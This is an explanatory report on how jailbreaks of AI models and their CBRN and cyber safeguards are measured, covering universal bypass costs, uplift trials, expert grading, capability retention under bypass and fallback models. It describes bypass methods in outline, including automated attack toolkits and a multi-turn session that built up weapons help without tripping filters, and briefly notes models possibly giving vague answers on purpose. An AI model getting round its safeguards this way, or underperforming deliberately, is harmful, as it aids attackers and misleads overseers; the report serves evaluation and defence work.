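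Anthropic's ASL-3 report contains the fullest argument for worrying most about universal bypasses. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a CBRN weapon. That person would therefore need a technique that keeps working as the questions change and leaves most of the model's ability intact, so that its answers don't become vague or inaccurate.

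Few people could find such a technique alone, so Anthropic thinks an attacker would most likely use one that somebody else has made public. The company can watch for public techniques, patch them, and pay people to report them. It expected effective ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, so an attacker would keep losing access during a long project.

The challenge supports part of this argument. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight. They needed an average of 50 hours, and none took less than an estimated 33. The last question alone took at least three hours. A grader also told participants how good their answers were, which is help a real attacker would lack. But the challenge used earlier classifiers. Anthropic planned to deploy smaller ones that blocked fewer innocent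 questions, and it conceded that these might be easier to bypass.

These results show that universal bypasses of a well-defended model were hard to find in early 2025, but not that an attacker needs one. That depends on the assumption about dozens of answers, and Anthropic admits to some doubt about it. A non-expert might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out over months without further help. Anthropic wrote that it was not confident about how likely this was, and it "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis. It still thinks that someone with months to spend would gain more from continuing advice, which seems reasonable, since experiments go wrong in ways that no one can anticipate in a plan.

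*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), gives some reason to take the doubt seriously. It disputes the common view that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. If a model can put most of what matters into words, a short period of access could be more useful to an attacker than Anthropic assumed. But this argument concerns how useful written advice is, and an attacker might still need a lot of it.

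The assumption is weakest outside biology and chemistry. An AI agent can carry out many steps after one instruction, so a single successful request may replace dozens of questions. In cybersecurity, the output may itself be the attack, with no laboratory work required. Anthropic wrote its argument for CBRN weapons, and applying it to hacking needs separate justification.

Several narrow bypasses might also substitute for a universal one. Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree, and in its challenge, people who could get the model to answer one question outnumbered those who could get it to answer all eight by about 85 to 1. If they had pooled their methods, they might have covered all the questions much sooner than any of them could alone. A lone beginner would find this harder, because they would have to know which questions to ask and which answers to trust, and each new technique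 would take more attempts. At a 5% success rate, getting thirty answers takes about 600 attempts on average, which gives a monitoring system many chances to detect them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that narrow bypasses in high-risk areas are still dangerous. Their example is the alleged cyber bypass that led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5. The government's reaction shows how seriously it took the report, but not how much the bypass helped anyone. Their general point holds for any harm that requires only one or two answers from a model. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against such harms, though it considers them less likely than the threats it focused on.

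### The cost of finding a universal bypass

Testers eventually break most systems, so several now measure how much effort it takes. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known bypass techniques and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal bypass. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a bypass that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

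Because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, the large gap between the models is more informative than the dollar amounts. The costs assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal bypasses in some models. A model that resisted these attacks may also be vulnerable to others. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote that a universal bypass had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had resisted the earlier attacks.

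Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5, which pays outsiders to report flaws, produced results consistent with FAR.AI's. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,000 hours of work, produced two bypasses for specific tasks and no universal one. Successful participants in the 2025 challenge needed about 50 hours each. The subjects and rules were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign of improvement.

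The UK AI Security Institute measures how much working time its experts need to bypass a model's safeguards. By December 2025 it had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. Getting past the protections against biological misuse took 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The testers used a publicly known technique on the earlier model but had to develop a new one for the later model. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

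The institute's latest published figure appears to be from spring 2026, when it developed a universal bypass of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours.

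The six-hour result for cybersecurity and the seven-hour result for biology come from tests on different subjects, so the shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards got weaker. Both times also depend on the people doing the work, who are among the most practised in the world. Working time may become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the search for bypasses. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

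All these measurements concern how hard it is to make a model comply, and the institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk.

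## What it takes to show dangerous uplift

To show uplift, a researcher has to compare two chances of success:

uplift = P(success with the baseline and the model) − P(success with the baseline alone)

Both chances must refer to the same kind of person attempting the same task. The table uses invented figures to show how much uplift can vary when a model gives the same good advice on a difficult laboratory procedure.

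| Person | Baseline | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | No internet | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Novice | Internet | 12% | 22% | 10 points |
| Novice | Internet and last year's free chatbot | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Expert | Internet | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The advice is equally good in all four rows, so an outsider who shows only that it is accurate hasn't shown which row applies.

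Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. In the first row, the model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed. Raising the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% is also a tenfold increase, but if 1,000 people tried, it would add only about one success, compared with about 180 in the first row.

### Choosing the baseline

Most trials use ordinary internet access as the baseline. A developer can also compare a new model with an earlier one to measure what the release adds. This comparison misses gains that accumulate over several releases. If each year's model adds 3 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, five years of releases add 15 points, but each comparison with the previous year's model shows only 3. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, captures the whole increase but attributes all of it to the newest model, including help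 that people could already get elsewhere.

In an April 2026 trial of planning in virology, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview both with no model and with an earlier model. hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives an average score of 0.27 for participants without a model and 0.68 for those using Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 for plans written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Only the second comparison isolates what Mythos Preview added, because the first also counts help that older models already provided.

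A competitor's model can also be the baseline. If it already gives an attacker the same help, holding back the new model protects nobody. But if every developer used this baseline, they could all release equally dangerous models without any of them finding uplift.

Who takes part in a trial also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. So a trial that recruits only novices could miss the people a model helps most.

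### Knowledge tests

The easiest way to gather evidence is to test the model without a user. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. The test conditions help explain the experts' low score. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

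These scores cannot establish uplift, because the test does not have people use the model for a task or measure what they could do without it. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a new model called Beam, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

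When models did worse than experts on knowledge tests, developers could cite the results to help rule out danger. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below argues that this no longer works because models now beat experts on most of the tests. A high score doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also found that many benchmark tasks had stopped being informative. Recent models had improved mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, so the harder questions may still be useful.

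### Trials in which people write plans

Uplift studies can supply the missing comparison. In one common design, some participants plan an attack with a model and others plan one without it, and experts grade the plans without knowing which participants had the model.

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024, with GPT-4 and 100 biology experts and students. The gains in accuracy were small and not statistically significant. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both results are out of date because today's models are far more capable.

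Amazon ran a much larger trial of a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes how 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most had to have taken at least one relevant college course, but nobody who had completed a degree in the field could take part. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget. One group planned with the model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned without the model, then used it to revise the plan on a second day. At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or organised crime graded each plan.

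Amazon counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range and the difference was statistically significant, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet graders judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, with the other two areas in between. Someone who read only the model's answers might have concluded that the model was dangerous in all four areas.

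The standard was strict, so the model could help and still be graded as giving "no material uplift". In chemistry, it improved the operational side of plans that participants had already drafted, but not enough to meet the standard. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are experts' estimates of what would have happened. In response to the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters before a wider release. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again.

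### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether novices could do biology tasks, not whether they could plan an attack. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, gave 57 novices tasks to do on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. In both studies, one group had only the internet and the other also had leading models from 2025.

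| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The first three rows come from the computer study and give average scores. The last two give the share of people who succeeded in the laboratory.

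In the computer study, novices with models outscored the experts on both the virology and the pathogen tests, although the experts had much less time. Across all eight sets of tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models (roughly 17 to 83) divided by the odds without them (roughly 5 to 95). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

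The models gave no advantage on Long-Form Virology, a virus design task. Both groups had received the scientific paper that describes the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to read the right source rather than search for it. A better baseline may therefore have removed the uplift. But this result is weaker evidence than the others because participants' instructions were missing a section and some models refused to help.

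About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out openly hazardous material, so developers may not have meant to block many of its questions. Most of the written tests also depended on just ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models.

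The laboratory trial is the strongest public evidence on novices, because participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. Hong and colleagues assigned them to the two groups at random, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know whose they were. The five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result reflects how much the models could help rather than how well the classifiers worked.

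Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of those with models and 12% of those without to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

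Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants who had them successfully grew cells about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

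An attacker would also face problems that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps. However, many participants may not have used the models well. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR concludes that the risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warns that trials like this may underestimate what models can do for more practised users.

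*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) offered another reason for the weak result. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA and then assembling them. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right pieces, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

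This success rate of 41% suggests that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held people back. The rate may not apply to everyone, since those who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which is a good reason to expect more uplift from them. A new trial would have to test whether novices using these models finish the work more often.

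### RAND's argument that models already help

Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that AI models already increased the risk of biological weapons. They said developers' safety assessments relied too much on poor benchmarks and overstated the need for tacit knowledge. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

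One objection is that accurate guidance from a model doesn't show what a person could do without it. If the same steps are in published papers, the person might have followed them anyway. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Transformer's February 2026 survey of the dispute, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting replied that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything put together, and trying and probably failing to find the pieces yourself. That is plausible, and the computer study supports it for novices answering questions, but it does not show that the person would then succeed in a laboratory.

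The other main objection concerns practical skill. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The newspaper adds that diagnosing a failed experiment is a skill nobody can learn from a textbook alone. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial are consistent with this, though the later finding about bad advice weakens that evidence.

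Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge have since gained some support. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. But if beginners can learn those skills from videos, the ability belongs in the baseline. The Norwegian case raises the same problem, because the man built his explosive without a chatbot. This evidence makes an attack look easier than many people assumed, but it does not show how much of the danger comes from models.

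### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can settle these questions. METR notes that a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The Active Site trial took eight weeks, after a team of four had worked on it for more than a year, and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

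In a precautionary determination, a developer treats a model as over a capability threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. It did have some evidence of uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that notable gains in Anthropic's own trial on acquiring biological weapons contributed to the decision.

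OpenAI took the same approach that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, though it wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" of meaningful help. In August, it made the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

The case for acting this early is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model could contribute to mass deaths, while adding them to a harmless one annoys some biologists and loses the developer some business. A developer might reasonably add safeguards even if it thought there was only a one in ten chance that the model was over the threshold.

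A developer can therefore apply the safeguards without conceding that anyone has shown the danger. A journalist who bypassed GPT-5's safeguards in 2025 could correctly write that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, but not that OpenAI had found the model could help a novice make a weapon. If the journalist's transcript lacks evidence of uplift, citing OpenAI's label doesn't make up for it.

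Failure to prove uplift doesn't show that there is none. Active Site's results are compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling of success on a typical task. To rule out dangerous uplift, researchers would need to test the relevant kinds of people and models in a trial large enough to exclude any effect that matters. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a small increase in the chance of success might be unacceptable, and smaller effects take more participants to detect.

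Some determinations have since become more definite. In June 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it "treated" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company judges the model to have this capability. OpenAI moved even faster in cybersecurity, taking less than a month to go from precaution to concluding that Astra was Critical.

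The open question at Anthropic is now whether its models reach CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can provide serious uplift and still be below the threshold. Anthropic later judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2.

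MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case against dangerous uplift rested on models failing to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice when people tested them. Later models could overcome those weaknesses, so the finding has to be checked again for each release.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the system card, reports that Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have reached CB-2 in November. In an exercise for that model, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not clearly said what score would have changed it. The time savings are based on estimates of how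 long the work would take without the model, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with people who worked without it.

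## What a bypassed answer reveals about the model's capability

Outsiders without a helpful-only model can reach a model's dangerous abilities only by bypassing its safeguards, so a successful bypass gives them evidence about both the safeguards and the abilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as a way to stress-test safety training and to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

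Request limits, like safeguards, can make it hard to measure a model's abilities through a released product. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, these limits can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Evaluators whom the developer invites before release may get fuller access but often have little time. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

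Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with poor access overlook some dangerous abilities, and overestimate others because they can't rerun a test or don't have the context to interpret it. Developers have grounds for caution, though, since a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with an attack.

### A correct answer sets a minimum

If a model answers a hazardous question correctly, it can do at least that much, provided the tester didn't put part of the answer into the question and the chatbot didn't copy it from a public web page. The tester may also have asked many times and published the best result. If a model gets a procedure right in one attempt out of fifty, an expert can pick out the good answer, but a beginner has to guess which one to trust.

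A refusal does not show the upper limit of a model's capability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, gives an example from Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. Vals tested Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which set off the model's classifiers. When Vals let another Claude model answer the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals counted them as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped to 94th place, although its scientific knowledge was the same in both cases.

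Poor answers are harder to interpret than refusals. The model may lack the knowledge to do better, but the bypass may also have made its answer worse, or the model may have been vague on purpose. In some products, a weaker model may have written the answer. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can more easily tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on its capability. Outsiders who see only the final answer usually can't make that distinction.

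### What an expert grader can judge

News reports often say that experts reviewed a chatbot's answers and found them dangerous. The experts could have been making any of four judgements, each of which requires different knowledge.

| Judgement | What the grader needs to know | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is hazardous | Which subjects the developer means to block | The safeguard failed |
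| The answer is accurate | The science, or the result of trying the instructions | The model can do at least this much |
| The answer is usable | What the intended user is able to do | This user could act on the answer |
| The answer adds something | What the same user could get without the model | Uplift |

Graders can make the first three judgements by reading the answer, if they have the right expertise and read all of it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a bypass of GPT-4 with a published success rate of 43%. The paper that reported the bypass had printed the beginning of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. The full answers that Souly and colleagues got contained nothing anyone could act on. If a newspaper blacks out all but the opening of an answer, readers cannot check whether the rest is usable.

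Souly and colleagues built a better automated grader, called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer by this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer therefore scores about as low as a refusal. When the researchers compared several graders with human judges, a simple check for refusals overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01.

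A high score on this test is still no evidence of uplift, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. They did this so that other researchers could publish the results safely. A convincing answer can also be wrong, although they reduced this problem by choosing questions whose answers people can verify.

Whether an answer is usable depends on who is using it. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, a technique scores lower if it produces a mix of good and bad outputs that only an expert could sort, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

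Graders need a baseline to judge whether an answer adds anything. Experts can guess from memory whether the information is easy to find, but because they know where to look, they may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner to find. They may also overestimate the difficulty if they haven't checked what last year's free chatbots will write. In Amazon's trial, graders gave the model's chemistry instruction high marks, but it did not produce material uplift.

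A better test would give graders three answers to the same question: one from the bypassed model, one that a beginner put together with a search engine, and one from an older model that anyone can use. Graders shouldn't know the source of each answer, because they may be quicker to call an answer dangerous if they know it came from a jailbroken model. Suppose they give the bypassed answer 8 out of 10, the beginner's answer 3 and the older model's answer 7.5. The bypassed model then looks much more dangerous than a search engine, but it adds only half a point to what people could already get from the older model. Even this test gives weaker evidence than a trial in which people attempt the task.

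Developers can run a quick version of this comparison themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic gave less capable models the tasks from a disputed report on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that these models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can repeat the test because several of the models were publicly available.

### Alice's tests of extremist scenarios

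The firm Alice's February 2026 tests are a useful example of how far expert review can go. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, explains that Alice's testers posed as a lone individual seeking help with biological weapons and explosives from several leading models. PhD-level specialists in chemistry and biology ranked the outputs for safety, veracity and actionability. Alice counted an output as a failure if the experts judged it both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on.

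These ratings correspond to the first three judgements in the table. They are good evidence that the models gave answers their safeguards should have stopped, and that they had at least the knowledge in those answers. The most worrying session ran to 54 pages and covered the whole process from acquiring dangerous biological material to using it. The help built up through requests that each seemed reasonable given what had come before, and no filter blocked any of them.

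The gradual build-up makes the answers harder to grade. An expert who reads them one at a time might find that each could have come from a textbook. The value to an attacker may lie in having them all in one place, in the right order and adapted to the same plan, so a fair test would compare the whole conversation with what someone else assembled in the same number of hours without the model. Graders would also have to ask how much the tester contributed. Alice's testers designed each request to seem proportionate, and a real beginner might not know what to ask next.

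Klempner reports no such comparison with either a search engine or another model. He also doesn't give a failure rate or name the models, so readers can't tell whether the 54-page session was typical. Klempner works at Alice, which sells trust-and-safety services to companies that use generative AI, so the firm stands to gain if developers decide their models need more testing.

Klempner accepts that the information is often already online, but argues that models help people act on it by diagnosing what went wrong. He adds that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, about half of would-be attackers give up. If that is right, a model that halved the effort would roughly double the number who carry on, even if it provided no new information.

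That is a serious argument, and a reason for researchers to measure the time a model saves as well as the quality of its answers. But Alice didn't measure the time saved, and its testers didn't run any experiments that could fail. Saving time on one step may not be enough either, as the Active Site laboratory trial found.

### How much ability survives a bypass

Even a perfect grader can assess only the answer that the bypass produced, which may be worse than the model's best. Capability retention is the share of a model's normal performance that it keeps while someone bypasses its safeguards. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right under a bypass, its capability retention is 75%.

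Early research found that bypass techniques could greatly reduce the quality of a model's answers. Souly and colleagues tested 37 techniques on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both cases, the techniques that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse. This helped explain why so many published success rates suggested better answers than the models had given.

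Nikolić and colleagues wanted answers they could mark as right or wrong, which is difficult with real weapons questions. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used eight types of bypass to get the answers anyway. Some techniques barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. A technique's success at getting an answer had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy. Larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones, so in 2025 it was reasonable to hope that bypasses would continue to make the answers attackers got less accurate as models improved.

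Results from newer models have weakened that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. The researchers work at Anthropic and used only Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

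| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, bypassed | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from CloningScenarios, a test of planning DNA cloning experiments. On the other four tests, the average loss was only about 3.5%. Even while bypassed, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 did normally. An attacker may therefore do better with a bypassed strong model than with a weaker model that has no safeguards.

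The percentages understate what Haiku 4.5 lost, because guessing alone would score about 25% on WMDP Bio's four-option questions. Haiku 4.5 lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, while Opus 4.6 lost about 3% of its advantage.

Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often misunderstood the reworked question, while stronger ones usually understood it. This may be why their result differs from the earlier one. Some of the techniques that did the most damage in 2025 rewrote the question heavily, and if the rewriting removes something essential, even a more capable model can't recover it.

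The 7.7% is an average over many techniques, most of which would be of little use to a real attacker because they don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest technique, an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's score at maximum thinking by only about 2%. The test did not include other layers of protection, such as monitoring.

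This matters for Anthropic's argument that an attacker needs a bypass that leaves most of the model's ability intact. That requirement rules out many techniques for a weak model but far fewer for Opus 4.6. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of ability to argue that a model is safe.

A bypass that works well for single questions may work badly for a longer project. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 thirty open-ended biology tasks to complete as an agent, using tools and other agents. It scored 58.6% without a bypass. Across nine bypasses it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from under 2% to about 76%. On the multiple-choice tests, the average loss for Opus 4.6 at its standard setting was about 11%. The agents kept to the bypass for only part of each task, so the result is a rough guide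 to what a skilled attacker would lose.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones, assuming that the losses would be similar. For each bypass, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the best score, but an attacker without the answer key couldn't tell which way scored best. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, while an attacker would need the model to write one.

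If a bypass is known to leave a model's ability almost intact, a poor answer is better evidence that the model can't do the task. Outsiders can check this without a helpful-only model by running a set of harmless questions with and without the bypass. If the score barely changes, the bypass probably isn't what made the hazardous answer poor. High retention isn't evidence of danger in itself, because a model that lacks dangerous capabilities can also retain all of its ability.

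### Answers from a weaker model

Some products pass a blocked request to a less capable model, called a fallback, instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps sent requests that set off its classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8. According to an Anthropic help page, Opus 5 now answers blocked requests in biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking techniques.

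Testers can easily miss the switch between models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers flagged about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. Vals reported a score of 93.18% for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, but about 38 percentage points of that came from answers by Opus 4.8.

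Anthropic now tells users that they will see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, but a cropped screenshot may leave out both. According to a separate Anthropic page about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation after a fallback. After one blocked question, that model can therefore also answer several later questions that no classifier would have blocked.

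If a fallback model gave the hazardous answer, the classifier on the stronger model worked as intended. Any failure was in the weaker model's safeguards, and the answer shows the minimum that the weaker model can do. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that this issue came up in June 2026, when Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs in a set of disputed screenshots.

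The opposite mistake is to treat a bland answer from the fallback as proof that the stronger model is harmless. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. This claim also helps Anthropic justify safeguards that had annoyed many biologists. But an outsider who asked Fable 5 about virology and got an unimpressive reply from Opus 5 would have no evidence against the claim. Testers should report which model answered each question and how they know.

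### Harmless demonstrations

Responsible researchers often avoid asking for anything dangerous, even after they find a way to get it. They may not want to create hazardous instructions, break the law or publish results they would have to redact. Instead, they show that the bypass works on a safe example, as Souly and colleagues did with questions anyone could research in an hour. Safer examples can reveal less about what else the same technique would release.

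One of the reports behind the Fable 5 dispute had this problem. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the research, wrote that the testers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws (quoted in Willison, 2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that several specialists believed nobody had shown a way to reach dangerous new capabilities. Fortune (2026) also noted that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the underlying model's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack on its own.

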